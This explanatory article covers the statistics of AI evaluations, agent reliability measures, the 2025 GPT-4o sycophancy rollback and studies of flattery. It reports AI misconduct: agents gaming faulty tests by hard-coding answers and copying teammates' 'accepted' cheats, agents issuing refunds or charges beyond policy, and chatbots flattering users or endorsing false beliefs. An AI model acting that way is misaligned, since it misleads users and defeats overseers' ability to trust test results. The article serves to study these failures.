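Five answers to the same question form a cluster, so a team that runs its 500 questions five times should not count the results as 2,500 independent answers. Entering 2,500 in the ordinary formula gives a margin of 1.6 points, but the correct margin is almost twice as wide. Zhou and colleagues found the same factor of about two in their data. With correct intervals, they could not separate 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in their ranking.

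Adding new questions is better than rerunning existing ones only if the new questions are affordable. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) mentions a benchmark of 510 annotated legal contracts that cost an estimated $2 million to build. Zhou and colleagues calculate that, on their benchmark, a second run is worthwhile once a new problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a run. They also recommend a pilot with two or three runs of each question, because a tester who runs each question only once cannot tell how much of the variance comes from the runs.

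Their ceiling comes from one benchmark at a temperature of 0.3, and it would be higher with more random settings or more questions of medium difficulty. It may well be different for agents. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts by coding agents on SWE-bench Verified. The score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked, and standard deviations between runs exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero. If the tasks vary independently, a standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks means that at least 45% of the variance comes from variation between runs. Repeating the runs could then narrow the interval by a quarter or more.

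The limit on repetition also disappears if the tester cares only about the fixed set of questions, as in a regression test, because the choice of questions is then no longer a source of chance. For the shop's chatbot, with the same median ceiling, the margin would be 1.8 points after one run of each question and 0.8 after five, and it would keep shrinking with more runs. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, separates "benchmark accuracy", on the fixed questions, from "generalized accuracy", on the wider population of similar ones. Some of the 22 models it examined differed clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. If a report gives an interval without saying which accuracy it is for, readers can't tell which claim it supports.

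Setting the temperature to zero removes the variance between runs, but Miller advises against it unless the tester wants to study the model at that setting. Suppose a model's chance of success on a set of true-or-false questions is spread evenly from 0 to 100%. At temperature zero, a 60% chance becomes certain success and a 40% chance becomes certain failure. The variance between questions therefore triples from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the total variance for a single run at the original setting. The tester gains no precision over that single run, and further runs can't add any.

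### Small tests and the rule of three

The factor of 1.96 relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. Bowyer and colleagues accept this approximation for benchmarks with thousands of questions, but argue that it misleads on the small, specialised tests that developers increasingly use. If the shop's chatbot passes 30 tests out of 30, the formula gives a standard error of √(1 × 0 ÷ 30) = 0, so the interval is 100% ± 0.

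The usual intervals fail most severely at perfect scores, but they are unreliable on small tests more generally. Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 evaluations, each with 3 to 100 questions, of models whose true accuracy they knew. At 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and they did worse on smaller tests. The Wilson interval, a 1927 formula that still works at scores of 0% and 100%, performed well even on small tests. So did a Bayesian interval, which starts by assuming that every accuracy is equally likely and updates that assumption with the results.

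For 30 successes in 30 tries, the Wilson interval runs from 88.6% to 100%. For the shop's 400 out of 500, it runs from 76.3% to 83.3%, against 76.5% to 83.5% from Miller's formula, so the objection makes little difference to a single score on a test of that size. It matters more when a large benchmark is made up of many small subtasks, each with its own score. Bowyer and colleagues also found that clustered standard errors failed on small tests, where only a Bayesian model of the groups gave intervals of the right width. In their tests, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the usual ones even when the starting assumption was wrong, which bears on the common complaint that this assumption influences the answer.

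There is a quick way to read a test with no failures. If the true failure rate is r, the chance that n independent tries all succeed is (1 − r)ⁿ. The upper limit, with 95% confidence, is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small r, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so r ≈ 3 ÷ n, which is known as the rule of three. After 30 successes in 30 tries, the failure rate could still be about 10% (9.5% without the approximation). The limit falls to 1% after 300 tries without a failure and to 0.1% after 3,000. The Wilson interval allows a slightly higher failure rate for 30 tries, mainly because it is two-sided and leaves only 2.5% for error at each end.

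The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent samples from the population of interest. If 300 tests are really 60 situations worded five ways each, the upper limit on the failure rate could be nearer 5% than 1%. The limit also does not apply to situations unlike those tested.

None of these intervals accounts for choices that stay the same throughout a test. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, points to the wording of the prompt, the temperature and the choice of model judge (a language model that scores the outputs). Each can change results enough to reverse a ranking. Suppose the wording of the shop's instruction to its chatbot happens to lower the score by two points compared with other reasonable wordings. With 500 questions, the margin of 3.5 points is larger than this error. With 5,000, the margin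 shrinks to 1.1 points, but the score is still two points too low. More data can therefore make the interval more misleading, unless the tester varies the wording as well as the questions.

### Developers' reports in 2026

By 2026 the methods were easy to obtain. *evalci* (2026) introduces a free software library that calculates intervals and comparisons from the results table an evaluation already produces. It also re-analyses one public comparison and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a 2026 review for the machine-learning conference ICLR, describes adoption as uneven.

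OpenAI, for example, published error bars for some of one model's scores but not others. Its safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), gives 95% intervals for a table of fixed jailbreak tests (prompts meant to get round a model's refusals) and describes one apparent decline as not statistically significant. Its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), has long tables of single scores without error bars. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, the model leads Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash by 96.0% to 95.3%, a gap of between one and two questions. According to a note, the scores are "the maximum at any effort", meaning the best result among settings for how long the model reasons. Taking the highest of several noisy scores favours lucky results, as ranking models on a leaderboard does.

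The same page reports that Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases in a test where the previous model did so 48% of the time. The improvement is probably real, since even a few dozen tries would separate those rates. But the page does not give the number of tries, so a reader cannot use the rule of three to tell whether the remaining risk might be 10% or 0.1%. Six days after publication, OpenAI updated the system card to caution that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

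Anthropic, where Miller wrote his paper, follows some of the advice. According to Vellum, a company that sells tools for AI developers, Anthropic's launch table for Claude Fable 5.1 gives a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points for each model on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work on a computer. Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% and its predecessor 24.7%, a gap far larger than the margin of error. OpenAI later reported 64.6% for Astra on the same benchmark. If Astra's standard error is similar, the unpaired margin of error on the difference is between 9.7 and 12.5 points, so Astra's 12-point lead over Fable 5.1 is close to that margin and may fall within it.

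A paired comparison of results on each task might settle the matter, but developers often have only their rivals' total scores. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's summary of Anthropic's June system card for Claude Fable 5, notes that Anthropic averaged its own scores over five trials but took competitors' scores from their published reports. Averaging reduces the run-to-run variance in Anthropic's scores, but nobody can make the paired comparison that Miller recommends without the competitors' answers to each question.

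## Fifteen models, five runs of each task: success rate and reliability

Averaging over repeated runs gives a more precise estimate of an agent's success rate, but it doesn't show how the failures are spread across tasks. Suppose the shop replaces its chatbot with an agent that can issue refunds, and 90% of its runs succeed. The agent might fail every time on one kind of refund, which the staff could then handle themselves. Or it might fail one run in ten on every kind, and nobody could predict which customers' refunds would fail.

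### Counting successes over several runs

Two measures help to separate these cases. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed, both averaged over the tasks. pass@k suits work where someone can check several attempts and keep a good one, such as a short program that comes with tests. pass^k suits customer service, where every customer depends on a single run. If each run succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others:

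pass^8 = 0.9⁸ = 0.43

The table compares three agents with the same average.

| Agent | Average | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| succeeds in 90% of runs on every task | 90% | nearly 100% | 43% |
| always succeeds on half the tasks, and in 80% of runs on the rest | 90% | nearly 100% | 58% |
| always succeeds on nine tasks in ten, never on the tenth | 90% | 90% | 90% |

In practice a tester has n runs of a task, c of them successful, and estimates:

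pass^k = (ways to choose k of the c successes) ÷ (ways to choose k of the n runs)

With four successes in five runs, six of the ten possible pairs of runs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.6. Squaring the success rate would give 0.64, but this method slightly overestimates pass^2 on average.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k and a benchmark in which agents serve the customers of an online shop or an airline. A second language model plays the customer, so the conversation differs from run to run. The test oracle compares the final state of the database with the one correct state and checks that the agent's messages contain any figures the customer needed, but otherwise ignores the wording. This is fast and objective but incomplete, because an agent can pass even if it processes a return without the customer's confirmation, which the shop's policy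 requires.

On the retail tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of runs, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, pass^8 would have been 2%, so GPT-4o must have solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely. Newer models still show a gap between average success rate and reliability. On *E-Bench* (2026), which tests multi-step work in realistic product settings, the leading model, Kimi-K3, averaged 73.8%, with a pass@3 of 87.6% and a pass^3 of 58.8%. *SEATauBench* (2026) divides pass^3 by the average success rate, so a less capable but consistent agent can score well. By that measure, Kimi-K3 would score 0.80.

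Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentLens* how often an agent passed each task. They wrote 16 coding scenarios, paired each with a neutral and a bad-tempered simulated user, and ran the agent, built on the GLM-5.1 model, five times on each of the 32 combinations.

| Runs passed | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of combinations | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 15 |

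The average success rate is 72.5%. In 97% of combinations, at least one of the five runs passed (pass@5), and in 47% all five did (pass^5). Half the combinations therefore passed in some runs and failed in others. The overall quality index averages these passes with five scores from a model judge, and its standard deviation was only 0.94 points out of 100. A developer who looked only at the index would have thought the agent was stable. Podivilov and colleagues chose a mid-range model because they expected it to vary, so stronger models may vary less.

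### Four dimensions of reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026) measured how agents fail as well as how often, using four dimensions of reliability drawn from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model attempted 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that requires web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The team ran each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. This setting removes random sampling but not the effects of server load.

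Consistency is the degree to which an agent behaves the same way when nothing has changed. Its main measure is:

outcome consistency = the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five runs agree, 0.36 if one differs and 0.04 if two differ. An agent that always fails a task is therefore perfectly consistent on it. GLM-5.1's results in the coding study would score 0.59. With only five runs, a task that an agent completes half the time will score 0.2 on average instead of the correct 0, because five runs cannot split evenly and sometimes all agree.

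An early version of the paper used a faulty formula that scored a task zero unless every run had the same result, which made agents look less consistent than they were. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's public scoreboard, four readers independently reported the mistake, and the published paper corrects it.

The consistency score also covers whether the agent takes the same kinds of action, takes them in the same sequence, and uses similar amounts of time and money. These matter because an agent can behave differently across runs that produce the same result. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Order*, ran clinical agents five times on identical inputs. With one small open model at a temperature of 0.7, the medical orders differed between runs in all 43 tasks where the agent placed any. In 22 of those tasks, the benchmark reported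 the same failure every time, so outcome consistency would have been perfect.

Robustness is the success rate under changed conditions divided by the normal success rate, with a ceiling of 1. Rabanser and colleagues made three kinds of change:

- GPT-4o rewrote each instruction in five informal ways, with typos and abbreviations.
- Each call to a tool had a 0.2 probability of triggering a fault, such as a timeout or a server error.
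- The tools used different formats, such as "2:00 PM" for "14:00:00" or "flightNumber" for "flight_number".

Predictability concerns whether an agent can tell when it has failed. After each task the researchers asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100, and sorted the answers into groups of similar confidence:

calibration = 1 − the sum over groups of (share of tasks in the group) × |success rate − average confidence|

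Suppose an agent reports 90% confidence on 60 tasks and gets 45 right (75%), then reports 60% on another 40 and gets 22 right (55%). Its calibration is 1 − (0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05) = 0.89. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence on every task is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. A separate measure, discrimination, is the share of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the agent was more confident about the success. The overall predictability score, the Brier score, reflects both calibration and discrimination, and is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result.

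Safety here covers only how often an agent breaks a rule and how much harm could follow. GPT-4o judged each run from its record. The score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) gives examples from τ-bench's airline tasks. One agent refunded $200 where the rules allowed $100, and another charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method when the customer had a budget of $1,000. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score, which averages the other three dimensions, because an average could hide a rare disaster.

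### What changed over 24 months

Success rates rose quickly, but reliability improved little. It rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Across both benchmarks, the most reliable agent on Princeton's tracker succeeds 74.6% of the time and scores 0.87 for reliability, while the least reliable succeeds 16.7% of the time and scores 0.69.

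Those figures somewhat exaggerate how far reliability lags, because a score that starts at 0.69 has little room to grow. The better agent's failure rate is 3.3 times lower, while its shortfall from perfect reliability is 2.4 times lower.

Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model can solve a task in more ways, so its runs vary more. Agents also tended to take similar kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Smaller models may be consistent partly because they fail the same tasks every time. The least accurate agent on the tracker has the fifth-highest outcome consistency, 0.80, which it could reach only by failing most tasks in every run.

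All 15 agents lost more of their success rate to rewordings than to tool faults. On the tracker, robustness to faults ranges from 0.81 to 1.00, and robustness to rewording from 0.76 to 0.96. Rewordings reduced success most on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of the question can start a different web search. τ-bench allows only a few valid sequences of actions, so a misreading has less effect on later steps.

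The test of tool faults was milder than the 0.2 probability implies. In the published pseudocode, the testing software retries a failed call up to three times before the agent sees an error, with success probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The chance that a fault reaches the agent is therefore:

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

An agent that made ten calls would meet a lasting fault in about one task in five. Some of the rewordings also changed the task. One original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and one rewording asks directly about Paris, which removes two steps. A rewording could also drop a detail and make the task harder, and Cho and colleagues found that about 40% of the failures they inspected in such tests were not real faults. There is still sound evidence that wording matters, but this comparison cannot establish that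 agents handle broken tools better than casual typing.

Calibration improved clearly in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Higher success rates could account for part of this, even if agents were no better at judging their own work. An agent that always reported 90% confidence would have a calibration of 0.27 at a success rate of 17% and 0.90 at a success rate of 80%. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Claude Opus 4.7 was underconfident on GAIA. Discrimination better tests whether an agent can flag its own failures. It improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse. Even on τ-bench, most agents' confidence did not help identify the tasks they had solved.

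Recent models also broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

### Faulty tasks and leaked answers

The airline part of τ-bench originally had 50 tasks. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 because Cuadron and colleagues found in 2025 that the other 24 contained errors, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. These errors remained even though Yao and colleagues had designed each task to have a single correct outcome and had refined the instructions by running an agent and reading its conversations.

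Removing the faulty tasks raised every agent's success rate and nearly always improved predictability and safety. An agent that solves a task and reports high confidence looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Consistency did not reliably improve, because an agent that is marked wrong every time due to a faulty key already counts as perfectly consistent. Repeating a test cannot reveal an error in its oracle, and pass^k attributes the oracle's errors to the agent.

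GAIA had the opposite problem, since agents could get credit without doing the work. The folder holding each task's input also contained the correct answer, the file paths revealed the benchmark's name, and copies of the answers were available online. The Princeton team found and fixed all three problems. It also found that a missing software component had made agents fail every task with an Excel spreadsheet. These are all ordinary software faults in the test setup, and conventional testing could have caught them.

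Only 26 airline tasks are left in τ-bench, so each one accounts for almost four percentage points. With so few tasks, confidence intervals are wide, and small differences between agents mean little.

### Would better agents simply be reliable?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs a separate measure because two agents with the same success rate can fail in very different ways. They accept the objection that sufficiently capable agents will be reliable anyway, but only for an agent that never fails, which is consistent by definition and can always report full confidence. They expect agents to fall short of that for the foreseeable future because benchmark designers keep writing harder tasks.

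A success rate of 99% is a harder case, because users might accept the remaining failures even if nobody could predict them. But in *New Paper*, a post about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say they think an agent that works alone when the stakes are high would need a rate of 99.9% to 99.999%. Tests of this size could not confirm such rates. By the rule of three, confirming even 99.9% requires about 3,000 independent runs without a failure, while five runs of 26 tasks give 130 runs that are not independent.

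The post also concedes that a straight line through the results so far would reach perfect reliability in three years. Rabanser and colleagues reject that projection because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. Results from models released after May 2026 would be the first evidence for or against this expectation.

Another objection is that consistency is not always desirable. A brainstorming tool should not produce the same ideas every time, and an agent that can vary its approach may get past obstacles that stop a more rigid one. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can reweight the dimensions or leave some out. That is reasonable, but it means the overall score cannot rank agents for every purpose. They also think an agent can be less reliable if a person approves its work before it takes effect.

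The paper lists further limits. It used two benchmarks, with one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) for each. A model judged safety, and other researchers could justify different measures. Running the agents at temperature zero may also make them look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best results.

Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. For agents, nobody has settled what counts as a failure, which requests will arrive or how their environment may change, so Rabanser and colleagues instead use measures they call a working substitute. Ordinary software has this problem too, though to a lesser degree, since a web browser also has to handle pages that nobody listed in advance.

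### When runs influence one another

Pass^k assumes that one run's result does not affect another's. Even separate agents can share weaknesses. *Taxi* (2026) examines four agents, built on different models, that judged whether 2,737 warnings from a code-checking tool were real. All four were wrong on 574 warnings, compared with about 120 expected if their errors were independent. Nearly half of the shared errors came from a single code repository, but even without it, shared errors were almost five times as common as chance would predict. Asking a second agent to check the first therefore helps less than multiplying their error rates would suggest.

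Agents that can see each other's work may copy it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to see whether cheating spreads. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one test required a wrong answer. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed the test, or stop and report the fault. It could also break its instructions and cheat by writing code that detected the test and returned the required answer.

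When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then placed agents in teams with a shared file of their teammates' code, where code that had passed the tests was labelled "accepted". In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33% cheated. A follow-up experiment traced the rise to one sentence in the instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

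Other experiments kept the cheat the same and changed its context. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who then saw one still cheated. With a warning from an honest teammate, the cheating rate was 20% when the cheat had no label and 82% when the file labeled it accepted. The agents seem to have treated the label as permission to cheat and the code as a way to do it, since no correct solution could pass the faulty test.

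Vaid also connected agents in networks of 256, where each agent could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheating agent in each network. 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But when the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

Results differed sharply between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see an accepted cheat. Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat. The percentages therefore do not show how often cheating occurs in real teams of agents.

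The experiments show that testers can badly misjudge a team of agents if they only test agents individually. If 16 agents each cheated 7% of the time independently, we would expect about one to cheat. But if one accepted cheat is visible to the other 15 and they copy it at the rate Vaid found, about 14 of them will cheat too. The results of agents that share a record are also correlated, so 256 such agents provide much less evidence than 256 separate runs. Vaid recommends that developers also evaluate models in settings where agents can see each other's graded work.

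## The GPT-4o update that passed its tests and was withdrawn

Many requests to a general chatbot have no stored answer to check the reply against, so companies also measure whether users like the replies. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, after users in a trial liked the new version. The company withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them even when they were wrong.

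Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects replies that users reported. When one user wrote that they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

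OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. Staff watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. The change took effect quickly because it required no retraining. On Monday they began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

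### What each check reported

OpenAI's review process had five parts. The last was an A/B test, which compares two versions by giving each to a random share of users.

| Check | What it covers | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | stored tasks in mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | generally good |
| Expert testing ("vibe checks") | experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves | some testers thought it felt slightly off |
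| Safety evaluations | mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | no scores published |
| Red teaming | deliberate attempts to make a model fail, for the most advanced models and risky new products | none reported |
| Small A/B test | votes, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns | users seemed to like it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI's published rules for its models already prohibited it, and staff had discussed the risk for some time, but nobody had turned the rule into a test that a release had to pass. Offline evaluations have no equivalent of a coverage figure to reveal such a gap, so good results on mathematics, coding and personality could make the testing look complete.

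Accounts differ on how clearly the testers warned of the problem. OpenAI says they did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for their New York Times article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version, known internally as HH, too eager to prolong conversations and to validate the user in over-the-top language. Three employees told them that the team had opened a chat channel to discuss the sycophancy. If these accounts are right, the testers had identified the fault, and managers had more than a vague concern to act on.

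### How the update came to flatter

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes the highly rated replies more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights affect how the model behaves.

The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, the chatbot's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes on replies. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the votes probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

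Changes that are harmless separately can cause a problem together. Suppose the main training signal scores a flattering reply one point below an honest one, and each of three changes favours flattery by 0.4 points. With any one change, the honest reply still leads by 0.6 points. With all three, the flattering reply leads by 0.2, and training starts to push the model towards flattery. In ordinary software, parts that work separately can also fail together, so programmers write integration tests to catch such failures. OpenAI did evaluate the combined model, but its evaluations did not measure flattery.

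In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) infers that OpenAI trained a second model to predict users' votes and that GPT-4o then learned to exploit those predictions. He also relays the researcher John Schulman's suggestion that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and rates the reply. A rater who didn't write the prompt has less reason to reward flattery aimed at someone else.

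Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each change contributed. The company called its explanation an early assessment, and Georgetown Law noted three months later that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification.

### When the test shares the fault

OpenAI also counted the votes in its A/B tests. Suppose the shop's customers tell its chatbot what they believe about a tax rule and ask whether they are right. Of every 100 customers, 60 are right and 40 are wrong. The old chatbot corrects the 40, while a new one agrees with everybody. Customers give a thumbs-up to 80% of replies that agree with them and to 50% of replies that correct them.

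| Per 100 customers | Old chatbot | New chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Correct replies | 100 | 60 |
| Thumbs-up votes | 48 + 20 = 68 | 80 |

If the shop trains on these votes, agreeing with customers earns more reward than correcting them, so training moves the chatbot towards the new behaviour. If the shop then runs an A/B test and counts votes, the new chatbot wins by 12 points. Collecting more votes doesn't fix this. With 10,000 votes on each version, the margin of error is about 1.2 points, so the shop can be nearly certain that customers prefer the new chatbot, even though it misinforms 40% of them.

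The test's oracle is faulty, though its randomisation and statistics are sound. The training signal has the same fault, so the test passes exactly the errors that training introduced. A test that put the 40 mistaken beliefs to both chatbots and scored their answers against the tax rules would catch the problem, because the old chatbot would score 40 out of 40 and the new one 0.

OpenAI's A/B test also included side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that people given HH were more likely to come back daily. But if people enjoy flattery, they will also choose it in a direct comparison and return for more of it, so agreement among the three measures is much weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

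An A/B test also shows only how a new version differs from the old one. The late-March update that OpenAI restored was itself sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly said the same of "the last couple of" updates. OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. If HH had been only as flattering as the version before it, even an A/B test that measured sycophancy would have found no difference.

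### Numbers against impressions

Before the launch, the update did well in automated evaluations and A/B tests, but some testers had misgivings. OpenAI launched it because of the good results, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake in the episode was overruling the testers on the basis of those results.

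The decision was easier to defend at the time than it looks now. Lambert estimates that a release like this one is measured on hundreds of signals, nearly all of which looked strong. He adds that new models often seem odd in ways that are hard to pin down, and that testers can convince themselves that a model is fine or that it isn't. Suppose that one update in 20 has a serious fault, and that testers feel uneasy about that one and four of the 19 sound ones. A company that blocked every update they doubted would hold back four sound updates to stop the faulty one.

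That could still be worthwhile if a delay lasts a week and a bad release reaches hundreds of millions of people. Judging this would require knowing how often OpenAI's testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. The company's account doesn't include that record, which would be short anyway, with only five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024.

OpenAI presented the choice as one between launching and withholding the update, but its staff could also have tested whether the experts' unease was justified. Although such unease is weak evidence that a release is bad, it is a good reason to look for a specific fault. The staff could have written a hundred prompts in which the user holds a false belief or proposes a bad plan, run the old and new versions on all of them, and counted how often each version agreed with the user. Public test sets for sycophancy already existed, and Anthropic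 had built an evaluation for it in 2022.

After the incident, OpenAI committed to treating behavioural problems, such as deception, unreliability and problems with personality, as grounds to block a launch, even if the only evidence is a rough measure or a tester's judgement and the A/B test results are good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before release, try some updates on volunteers first, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations.

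Some of this is visible in later releases. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported a sycophancy score of 0.052 on stored conversations, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). OpenAI now also measured sycophancy in early A/B tests, where it was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. In October, OpenAI added an evaluation of emotional reliance on the chatbot, which its researchers had been studying in April but which was not yet part of the release checks.

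OpenAI continued to use user preferences in training. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that decides which model answers a request and learns from users' preference rates along with measured correctness. The commercial pressure also remained. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the head of ChatGPT warned staff in October that the safer version wasn't connecting with people. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reports that OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when it was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy.

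### Whether people prefer flattery

If people reliably prefer flattery, any test based on their approval will favour it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that did one or the other. Participants rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, and in the two experiments for which the paper gives a percentage, those who received them were 13% more likely to say they would use the AI again. The endorsing replies also made participants more convinced they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends.

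Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found a slight preference for a less sycophantic chatbot. They had 1,510 people make decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. Before some of the decisions, participants talked to an ordinary chatbot or to one instructed to make them feel confident in their first inclination. On average, 62% of the ordinary chatbot's arguments supported that inclination, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic one. Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again, though that last difference could be due to chance.

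The two results are compatible because the experiments compared different things. Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral version, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared a moderate level of flattery with a higher one. People may well like a chatbot that takes their side but tire of one that flatters them too much. The trial of HH fits this explanation less well, since users liked a version that was more flattering than usual, but HH had other improvements that may have been why they liked it.

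The winner of an A/B test can also depend on which outcome the test measures. In *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, Lee (2026) describes an experiment by Braden Hall and William Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot. Those whose chatbot validated them enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again, while those whose chatbot challenged them felt they had learned more and wrote longer replies.

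Flattery isn't always harmful. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who started out leaning in opposite directions ended up closer together if they talked to the ordinary chatbot than if they talked to no chatbot. The chatbot slanted its arguments but still gave useful information.

### Sycophancy in newer models

Conlon and Schwardmann also sent their opening messages to 102 other models, including several from 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's inclination than against it, and they found no significant trend since 2024.

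Models do worse when a user keeps arguing. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models on 100 questions that each rested on a false belief. A language model played a user who rejected the correction and made a new argument at every turn. The table shows how often each model had endorsed the false belief by a given turn.

| Model | Within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|
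| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% |

These rates include the 2% to 8% of questions on which a model failed to give the correct position in its first reply. Few real users would keep arguing for 25 turns, so the first column is probably closer to ordinary use. Claude Sonnet 5 judged every model, including itself, but a person who checked 100 of its verdicts agreed with 88 of them.

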